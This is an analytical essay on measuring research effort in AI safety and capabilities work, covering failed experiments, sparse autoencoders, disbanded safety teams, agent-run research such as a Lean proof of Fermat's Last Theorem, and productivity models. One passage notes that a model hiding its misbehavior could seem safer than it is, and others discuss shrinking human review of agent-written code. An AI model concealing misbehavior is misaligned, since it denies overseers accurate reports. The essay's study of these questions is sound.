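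In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published an unusually complete tally of failures. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes how he set an AI agent to improve the training of a small language model. Each attempt ran for about five minutes on a single chip. In about two days the agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said he hadn't found these improvements himself, though he didn't consider them groundbreaking. Some were small adjustments to settings, and a few only changed the random numbers used in training.

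About 97% of the attempts failed, but all the chip time would have cost roughly $100 at the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume. Counting experiments would make this research look 35 times as large as counting improvements would. A high failure rate doesn't distort a comparison between two fields if failures are equally common and cost the same in both. Failures probably cost more in safety research, because researchers can seldom tell from a single number within five minutes whether an idea worked.

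### The case of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team took much longer to reach a verdict on SAEs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which need little compute and take a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model, with weights chosen from labeled examples. SAEs might have been expected to cope better with unfamiliar requests if they had found the concepts that the model really uses. The team cited this result and parallel work when it decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment".

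Other tests had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods did about as well as SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Two members of the DeepMind team were coauthors, so this check wasn't entirely independent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), who came from other institutions, took a different approach in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial data with known features and measured what share of those features SAEs recovered. Three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9% of them, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

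That gap helps explain why the technique stayed popular for so long. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticizes most earlier studies for judging SAEs by indirect measures, such as how accurately they reconstruct a model's internal activity. Korznikov and colleagues show that an SAE can do fairly well on reconstruction while missing nearly all of the true features.

This effort did produce some output, since other researchers learned that linear probes can detect harmful requests well with little compute, and that reconstruction is a poor test of an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues say SAEs may still help with other tasks, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes continued work on more ambitious versions as reasonable. But the same knowledge might have taken far less work if a few teams had compared SAEs with simpler methods at the start. A headcount taken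 at the height of the enthusiasm would have shown dozens of people working on interpretability in either case.

### Teams that close

Companies also drop safety work for reasons unrelated to the quality of the ideas, as OpenAI did with its short-lived Superalignment team. According to a former employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research*, the team had mostly been free to publish, so others could still use its finished work. But the team couldn't run some projects for lack of chips, and nobody learned whether they would have succeeded.

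Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams in early 2026. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, so it may not have belonged in a count of researchers. In August 2026, OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* calls Preparedness the third safety team the company has taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. According to CTech, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the change would bring safety research and model development closer together.

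Counting staff can't show which description is more accurate. If the former Preparedness staff do the same work on other teams, safety research hasn't shrunk, even though the company's team pages would list one fewer group. If their new managers give them product work, safety research has shrunk, even if their job titles still include "safety". Either way, a reorganization takes time and can interrupt projects that depend on people working together.

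A negative result and a reorganization can look the same from outside, since in both cases a group stops publishing on a topic. When DeepMind's team scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders, it explained why and described the test it had run, so other groups could judge whether the result applied to them. If a company drops a project without explanation, outsiders may wrongly conclude that the idea failed, or they may assume the company is continuing in private and avoid a topic that nobody is working on.

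### Failures nobody hears about

Most failed ideas in machine learning go unpublished, because reviewers favor methods that beat the existing ones. Karl and colleagues compare the research community to a learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback. They accept that duplicated successes do little harm, since at worst two similar papers appear at about the same time. Unpublished failures do more harm, because any number of teams can run the same unsuccessful experiment without knowing about the others.

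The coverage formula can show how much sharing failures helps over several years. Suppose 20 teams each try one of 100 ideas every year, and only 10 of the ideas work. Everyone hears about successes and stops trying those ideas. If teams also publish their failures, they find an average of 8.4 of the 10 good ideas in five years. If they keep failures secret, they find only about 6.5, even though each team never repeats its own failures. Publishing failures therefore produces about 30% more successes from the same 100 team-years of work.

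Neither safety nor capabilities researchers consistently share their failures. Capabilities researchers at large companies have commercial reasons not to publish theirs, but they can share them with colleagues inside the company. Small safety groups have to rely on publications and personal contacts. It isn't obvious which field wastes more work as a result, and the balance can change even if headcount doesn't, for instance if companies tighten their publication rules or conferences become more willing to accept negative results.

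Secrecy also makes it harder to tell from past work how much research a success requires. If Karpathy had published only the 20 changes that worked, readers couldn't have told whether the agent had tried 40 or 7,000. Most companies and research groups publish only their successes. Dividing those successes by a group's staff gives an average, but without knowing how many attempts failed and how many of those failures repeated someone else's, nobody can say whether twice as many people would have found twice as much.

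## Counting research done by AI agents

Karpathy's 700 experiments were run by a single agent on a single chip, and a headcount would record them as about two days of one person's time. A researcher can now direct dozens of agents at once, and most of the cost of their work appears in a company's accounts as computing rather than wages. Headcount used to be a fair measure of the amount of research labor in a field, though not of its quality. With agents, it no longer measures the amount either, and there is no agreed unit to replace it.

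### One theorem, many counts

The best-documented case comes from mathematics rather than AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. In 11 days, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude model translated a simplified version of Wiles's argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, provided the only human mathematical guidance, through occasional instructions such as a request to finish a particular theorem soon.

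| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Researchers giving instructions | 1 person for 11 days, or 0.03 FTE |
| People who built the agents' platform | at least 4, for an unknown time |
| Agents | dozens |
| Output tokens (fragments of text the agents wrote) | about 6 billion |
| Price of those tokens | about $240,000 |
| Lines of Lean code | 13 million |
| Theorems in the final proof | 29,511 |
| Results | 1 |

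The price is a rough estimate. It uses the rate of $40 per million output tokens from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but the agents ran on an earlier internal model, and the total leaves out the text they read.

Even the number of people is debatable. Anthropic's project timeline, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, says that a "small team" started the run and mentions a human reviewer. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, credits four people, including Peng, with building Prove2Me, the platform the agents used. Counting agents would not have predicted how much this platform mattered. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, which keeps a shared map of the dependencies between theorems.

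According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, one mathematician held a five-year grant for the same task. Five years is about 170 times the agents' 11 days, but that ratio is a poor measure of how much more productive agents made a researcher, because they also had the results of other people's work. They adapted 106 files from two human projects, followed one project's plan for the opening steps, and built on Mathlib, a large community library of Lean proofs. Lines of code are also a poor measure of the achievement, because the agents' own code is more than five times the size of Mathlib and isn't yet in a form that Mathlib's maintainers would accept.

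Like lines of code, agents are not a stable unit for counting research. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a rerun in which 1,000 agents using a newer model reproduced the proof in 30 hours. If the "dozens" of agents in the original run meant 50, the rerun used 20 times as many agents and 2.3 times as many agent-hours to prove the same theorem.

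### Labor or capital?

Economists usually count people's work as labor and machines as capital. An agent does the work of a person but runs on chips, so it could count as either, and the choice affects estimates of research effort. Suppose a lab has 100 units each of human labor and research compute, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5. It then buys 10 more units of compute to run agents that do as much work as its whole staff. Measured by headcount, research effort does not change. It rises by 5% if an analyst adds the 10 units to research compute, and by 33% if the analyst instead adds the agents' work to labor.

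Treating agents as labor makes more sense here, because writing code or planning an experiment is separate from running one. But agents and experiments draw on the same supply of chips. A lab that moves chips from experiments to agents gains labor and loses research compute, while its total compute and headcount stay the same.

Spending is also a poor guide to how much work agents do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where spending on Claude Code, a coding agent, reached $856 per developer in April 2026. At that rate, a year of use would cost about $10,000, far less than a developer's salary, yet by then the company labeled about 90% of its code changes as written by AI. Agents' share of the work therefore looks much smaller when measured by spending than by code changes.

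### Low apples and high apples

One reason agents are hard to add to a headcount is that they can do some research tasks very well and others not at all. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built their apple-picking model around this fact. Possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them eventually, while agents can reach only the lowest, a share λ₀ of the total. (The subscript distinguishes this share from the parallelization penalty λ.)

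Let x_H and x_A be the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds apples within reach. After people have spent x_H, any given apple has escaped them with probability e^(−r_H·x_H). An apple on a high branch only has to escape people. A low one has to escape agents as well, so its chance of remaining is the product of two such terms. Adding the two parts of the tree gives:

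share of apples remaining = λ₀e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ₀)e^(−r_H·x_H)

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, and agents can reach 30 of them. Each unit of money spent on people yields 20% of all remaining improvements, while each unit spent on agents yields 80% of the remaining improvements they can reach.

| Units spent | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
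| 1 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 36 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 89.3 | 30 |

The first agent run finds 24 improvements, and the first unit of human work finds 20. Only six more are then within the agents' reach, so a second run adds 4.8, while a second unit of human work adds 16. Agents can never find more than 30, however many runs the lab does, and people would find 30 with 1.6 units of work. If the lab already has one unit of human work, one agent run brings the total to 39.2 and ten runs bring it to 44, which is 12% more.

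Individual contributions don't sum to the total either. Alone, one unit of people finds 20 improvements and one agent run finds 24, but together they find 39.2 rather than 44, because both would have found 4.8 of the same improvements. Measuring each contribution by what the lab would lose without it gives 19.2 for the agents and 15.2 for the people, which sum to only 34.4. Any division of the 39.2 between people and agents therefore needs a rule for the overlap, and the model doesn't include one.

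In this example, a lab with a large enough budget should stop spending on agents after about 0.6 units, because people would find more with the next dollar. The stopping point doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so a richer lab would spend all the additional money on people. Agents also don't change people's rate of progress, since each unit of human work still finds 20% of what remains. A new generation of agents brings a one-time jump, and another jump requires better models or tools that raise λ₀.

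Evidence from a public contest supports the distinction between low and high branches. Since May 2024, participants have cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, over 77 successive records. Cunningham and Shetty describe two improvements made with AI help, which cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, a training method that people developed for the contest, cut it by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, on a "very loose reading of the evidence", that agents in March 2026 could advance well-studied optimization problems by about as much as a month of professional work, though elsewhere they put it at about a week.

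Models have improved a lot since then, and λ₀ depends on the task and the tools as well as the model. It was 1 for the Fermat proof, because the agents proved every theorem they needed. When λ₀ is 1, the second part of the formula disappears, and enough additional agents can replace any number of people. But λ₀ was evidently lower in the failed attempts, before the agents had Prove2Me. Translating a known proof follows a clear route, but Anthropic notes that recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, produced new mathematics.

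The model also leaves out some ways agents help. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that agents make people faster, and that a human discovery can open up new improvements for agents to find. Both effects would make agents more valuable than the example suggests. A shortage of compute for experiments, which the model also omits, would make them less valuable.

### More agents or better agents

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the apple-picking model's assumption that agents are plentiful, because the chips they run on are limited. The paper separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute, so more efficient models let a lab run more agents on the same chips.

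Tadepalli's model assumes that research needs every task and that more work on one task can't fully make up for too little on another. Let c be the share of tasks AI can do, L the number of human researchers and X the agents' work, measured in researcher-equivalents. If σ, which here measures substitution between tasks, is 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

research effort = 1 / (c²/X + (1 − c)²/L)

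This holds as long as agents do more work per task than people do. Past that point, people help with the automated tasks too, and effort is simply L + X. For a lab with 100 human researchers, the model gives:

| Agents' work, in researcher-equivalents | Effort if AI can do half the tasks | Effort if AI can do 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 364 | 1,099 |
| 10,000 | 396 | 5,525 |
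| Unlimited | 400 | 10,000 |

If a lab announced that its agent work had grown from 1,000 researcher-equivalents to 10,000, its research effort might have risen by 9% or become five times as large, and the announcement wouldn't show which. More capable agents don't help much on their own either. In the top row, raising AI's share of the tasks from half to 90% changes nothing because the lab has too few agents to take advantage of it.

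Tadepalli was motivated by a flaw in standard growth models, which add all researchers into one total. In such models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Adding agents to a headcount is the same mistake, at least when they can't do some tasks.

Tadepalli estimates from data on recent progress that efficiency is probably the tighter limit on whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. Its rate of return was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. But the data are weak, and estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The model also omits compute for experiments, and it treats an AI with better judgment than any human researcher as only a more efficient one.

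### More code, little more software

Since agents are hard to count, an alternative is to count what they do. Software provides the best evidence on whether that works, because developers record each stage of their work in detail. *Commits* are small saved changes to code. Developers bundle them into *pull requests*, which colleagues review before merging into the main program. A *release* then makes a version available to users.

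In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

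| Stage | Increase after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits | 2.8-fold (180% more) |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | 1.3-fold (30% more) |

The gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages people still control, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of only 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. At that value, if 1% more code initially led to 0.5% more finished changes, unlimited code would raise finished changes by only 26% without more human effort to finish them.

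In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The study covers mostly public code and can't measure quality directly, but lines of code would still have been a badly misleading measure of output.

He et al. studied 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Ten months later, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The researchers compared how developers' output changed after they started using AI with how it changed for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They concluded that AI had multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. The upper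 figure assumes that AI also caused the part of the increase that everyone shared.

The developers don't seem to have inflated their pull request counts. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. But a change can stay in place because nobody has noticed its faults or nobody uses it. He et al. say that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplished.

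Meanwhile, pull requests received less human review. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and automated review grew to cover 84%. A count of pull requests does not reflect these changes in review. The company's doubling is also compatible with the GitHub results, where pull requests rose 2.5-fold and releases by only 30%.

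Counts of AI activity in public code have grown much faster still. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but cautions that such figures don't show how much more usable software exists. Epoch AI instead estimates agents' work in human time, by asking three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. This puts people's and agents' work in the same unit, but it measures how much labor a change would take, not how useful the change is.

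### Do both fields benefit equally?

If agents raised output per person by the same factor in safety and capabilities research, a headcount ratio would be no worse a guide to relative output than before. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. For instance, a model that hides its misbehavior can seem to have become safer when it hasn't.

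In Demirer and colleagues' model, when agents' work needs human review, useful output can't exceed what the reviewers have time to check, however many agents are running. Suppose a person can check 20 capabilities results a week but only 5 safety results. Ten people in each field could then use 200 capabilities results and 50 safety results a week, even if their agents produced thousands of both. Safety research has few tools like Lean, which checked the proof in the Fermat project so that nobody had to read 13 million lines of code before trusting it.

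People may also check less as they direct more agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI, but less than 30% of those from people who run fleets of agents. The rate for people who now run fleets was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so automation explains only part of the gap. Skipped reviews probably do more harm in safety research, where replication also matters more.

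However, the difficulty of checking research varies within both safety and capabilities. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to struggle with pretraining, a core part of capabilities research, because testing whether a change works at large scale is slow and expensive. Some safety results are easy to score, such as the number of harmful requests a detector catches in a labeled test set. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that automation could produce better tools for overseeing AI.

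At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by about 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. If research code follows the same pattern, a small safety group with a new project could gain more than engineers who maintain a large training system. The developers who used AI most gained the most, and light users gained nothing, which favors groups that can afford more agents. Few small nonprofits could spend $240,000 on one project. But some projects cost less. Anthropic researchers with three personal subscriptions used agents to produce a computer-checked proof of another major theorem in three days.

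Access to the best models probably favors capabilities research. The Fermat agents ran on a model that Anthropic hadn't released. Safety researchers inside the company may be able to use such models, but most of the safety researchers in McAleese's count work elsewhere and have to wait for a release. Each time a company's internal agents improve, its own staff get the first chance to work on the problems those agents can newly solve.

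Nobody has measured the net effect. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether productivity gains differed between safety teams and other teams, and urged companies to track this. Neither of the two coding studies separates safety work from capabilities work.

Unequal productivity gains from AI agents would most distort comparisons of trends, which assume a constant ratio of safety to capabilities productivity. For example, if agents tripled output per person in capabilities research over two years and raised it by half in safety research, the ratio of safety output to capabilities output would fall by 29% a year with no change in either headcount. The estimated difference in headcount growth lowers that ratio by only 7 to 14% a year.

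## Inputs set against measured progress

Differences between researchers, scarce chips, repeated work and AI agents all affect output per researcher. Measuring how much headcount and output diverge in practice requires tracking both over a long period, as economists have done for computer chips.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, started from an identity:

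growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown by about 35% a year. Maintaining that rate came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did at the start. Research productivity, measured as percentage growth per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of more than 18.

In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of "researchers" by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing the total by the average income of male college graduates. The result is the number of people the money could have hired at that income rather than a headcount, so it counts spending on equipment and gives well-paid researchers more weight.

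The answer also depends on whose spending is counted. When Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors, their estimate of the increase fell from 18-fold to 8-fold. By the same method, the increase for Intel alone was 347-fold. Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of its increase came from a small company becoming a large one. Judging the field by Intel's spending alone would therefore make research productivity seem to have collapsed.

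Falling productivity distorts comparisons of trends only if it falls faster in one field than in another. Bloom and colleagues made 16 estimates for chips, crops, new drugs and treatments for disease, sometimes measuring the same field in two ways. In 12 of the 16, productivity fell by between 3 and 8% a year. The rates of decline in two fields within that range would differ by at most about 5 percentage points, which is less than the estimated 7 to 14% annual decline in the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. But over ten years, a 5-point difference would change the ratio of their productivities by about 40%.

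### Does progress make new ideas harder to find?

Growth models describe the effect of past progress with a parameter called φ. If A is the level a field has reached, such as transistors per chip, then:

yearly increase in A ∝ A^φ × number of researchers

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, explain the two cases. When φ is above 0, earlier discoveries help people make new ones, which economists call "standing on the shoulders of giants". When φ is below 0, researchers have already made the easy discoveries, which economists call "fishing out". Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

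growth rate ∝ number of researchers / A^(1−φ)

A constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth only if φ is 1. If φ is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more transistors than before, but percentage growth still falls.

The 2017 estimates imply a φ of about 0.8 for chips, −2.4 for the US economy as a whole, and between −6.2 and −3.5 for corn yields. At 0.8, each doubling of chip density requires about 15% more researchers than the last. Research productivity in the chip industry still fell quickly because density doubled more than twenty times. At −2.4, a single doubling would raise the number of researchers needed more than tenfold.

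This is why the same number of researchers can achieve different results in fields at different stages. For example, two fields could have equal numbers of researchers and the same φ, but one could have advanced four times as far from its starting level.

| φ | Growth rate of the more advanced field, relative to the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 (chips) | 76% |
| 0 | 25% |
| −2.4 (US economy) | 1% |

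Safety research doesn't necessarily have more easy discoveries left than capabilities research just because it is the younger field. In cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. A field can spend its first decades building the tools and knowledge that make discoveries possible, and a single value of φ can't describe both the rise in productivity and the later fall.

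In the long run, the number of researchers stops mattering for the growth rate. If φ is below 1 and staff grow at a steady rate, progress settles at:

growth rate of A = growth rate of researchers / (1 − φ)

A larger staff puts a field further ahead, but whether it keeps progressing quickly depends on how fast the staff grows. Even an exact ratio of headcounts therefore can't show which of two fields will progress faster.

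### What counts as one idea?

The strongest criticism of this work is that its result depends on how it measures progress. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that the 18-fold fall in productivity assumes each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly asks why anyone would expect going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density to take no more work than the first doubling.

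Guzey and colleagues also object that the measure of progress changes between fields. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved rather than percentage growth in life expectancy. For chips, they treated the growth of density as constant, so their productivity curve is simply the inverse of the spending curve.

Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentage growth because living standards have grown exponentially, and they asked whether anyone really believed that as few researchers of constant quality worked on chip density in 2005 as in 1975. Their reply is a good defense of the claim that exponential growth has become harder to sustain, and even Guzey and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed the same. But it doesn't refute Guzey and colleagues' main point, that whether the average chip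 researcher achieves less than in 1971 depends on the unit used to measure progress.

A fall in the average ability of researchers may also explain part of the decline. Ekerdt and Wu estimate from earnings data that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college and research drew on a wider pool. This effect should fade once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the whole economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. The fall in ability would explain about a third of that, measured in logarithms, or less if weighting researchers by pay already corrects for some of it.

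The φ of −2.4 for the whole economy also relies on a weak measure of output, total factor productivity, which compares what an economy produces with the labor and capital it uses. Guzey and colleagues note that this measure fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Taken literally, the fall means that research in those years produced negative progress. The −2.4 therefore deserves much less trust than the 0.8 for chips, where people can count the transistors directly.

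### Fifty years of AI inputs

For AI, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to explain about five decades of progress with two inputs. They used a Cobb–Douglas function, the version of the production function in which σ is exactly 1:

output = constant × K^0.2 × L^0.8

K is the computing power of all privately owned US computers, and L is the number of US computer scientists and systems analysts. With these exponents, doubling the number of people raises output by 74%, while doubling computing power raises it by 15%.

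Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from the accounts of US research organizations rather than estimating them from AI progress. Payroll makes up about 80% of the value these organizations add, and the method rests on the theory that each input in a competitive market is paid according to its contribution. They fitted only the constant, separately for each measure of output. The formula then accounted for 93% of the variation in AI patents and 88% in AI papers. It accounted for less of the variation in chess ratings (79%), an index built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset (73%), language modeling (71%) and image recognition (66%).

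Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because two quantities that both grow steadily for decades will fit each other well even if neither affects the other. The formula also fits best for papers and patents, which are the least informative measures of what AI can do. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while performance on the benchmarks doubled about every two and a half to three years.

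Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that the benchmarks improved faster because AI took a growing share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. This explanation is plausible, but it would mean the input series understated the growth of AI computing in the years when AI improved most. The labor series has a similar problem because it counts systems analysts, many of whom have never worked on AI. Douglas and Verstyuk stress the importance of researchers, but the evidence for weighting them heavily comes from payrolls, not from AI.

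### Training compute and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied a shorter period in much more detail. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's training compute, release date and developer.

The analysis converted each score to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after allowing for guesses) and used a regression to divide it into four parts. The first depends on training compute. The second is shared progress, which lifts all models released in the same period. The third is the developer's average advantage, and the fourth is the remainder, which is specific to the individual model.

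Compute accounted for most of the improvement at the frontier. The table breaks down the rise in score from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times as much training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's methods | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
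| Total | +2.5 |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Compute alone would have been enough for the whole improvement.

Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation in performance. Developers' own methods explained 14%, and 47% was specific to individual models. Shared progress let developers reach the same score with 7.5 times less compute by the end of the period. Small developers would have needed 61 times more compute to match the most efficient developer's results. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

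The frontier result depends on two models, and Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. They repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that scale was the main source of frontier progress. A bigger limitation is that they excluded reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added ten, frontier progress depended less on scale. The estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

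The regression also can't measure the switch to the Transformer as progress, because its data start in late 2022, when developers across the field were already using that design. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, and the regression attributes that growth to compute.

Mertens and colleagues had no data on researchers, and they measured the compute that went into finished models, not research compute. Their results therefore don't show how well research input predicts performance.

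### A forecast without researchers

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) left researchers out altogether when forecasting the time horizon of AI agents. METR defines this as the length of software task, in human working time, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve with the compute spent on experiments. They omit researchers because compute may plausibly be the main bottleneck and because leaving labor out keeps the link between compute and the time horizon simple. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. It also prevents the model from producing a runaway acceleration in which AI improves itself without more chips.

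Because compute and the time horizon had both grown at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. OpenAI projected that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. Under that projection, agents would reach one-month tasks in 2033, four years later than if the trend continued. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, which fits the theory, though they don't consider two families decisive.

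An appendix adds researchers back in, giving labor two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and assuming that OpenAI's staff keeps growing by 60% a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so compute accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the growth and staff for one-tenth. Researchers still matter in this version, since algorithms would stop improving without them, but their numbers add little to the forecast because compute grew so much faster and also improves models directly through larger training runs.

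If the work done by AI agents grows in step with compute, the compute-only formula still holds. But if models also become more efficient, research labor could grow faster than compute, and the forecast would underestimate the pace of progress.

### What inputs do predict

These studies make a reasonable case for counting some inputs. If effort and results have a stable relationship within a field, past data can show how much more effort the next step will take. Training compute for frontier AI models grew so much between 2022 and 2025 that even a rough estimate of it would have predicted which models were best.

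The prediction gets worse as the gap in compute narrows. If efficiency among models from the same developer and period follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found, a model with 5,000 times the compute of another would almost certainly score higher. With ten times the compute, it would score higher about 87% of the time, and with twice the compute, about 63% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

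Compute figures can therefore support statements about how far frontier models have advanced over several years, or about a company with a hundredth of its rivals' compute, but they are a weak basis for ranking companies with similar budgets. None of these results shows that headcounts predict capability. Only Douglas and Verstyuk compared headcount directly with AI progress, and they chose the weight given to headcount in advance. The results also don't support comparisons between safety and capabilities, because a relationship that holds in one field can have a different φ and a different unit in another.

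### Disagreement about the yardstick

Even capabilities research has no agreed unit of output. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay proposing perplexity as one. He argued that developers should use it to compare their models and as a basis for shared safety standards, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

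Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining but before any further training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. In natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

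Loss has an advantage over compute as a measure of research output because it also improves when researchers use the same compute more efficiently. But it misses much of what researchers now do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4 that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's capability index. The table gives the figures for OpenAI's models from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary.

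| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The research that separates o1 from GPT-4o produced no improvement in loss but a 15.5-point gain on the index. Dividing either result by the number of researchers would give a precise-looking productivity figure, but that figure would be zero if progress were measured by loss and positive if it were measured by the index.

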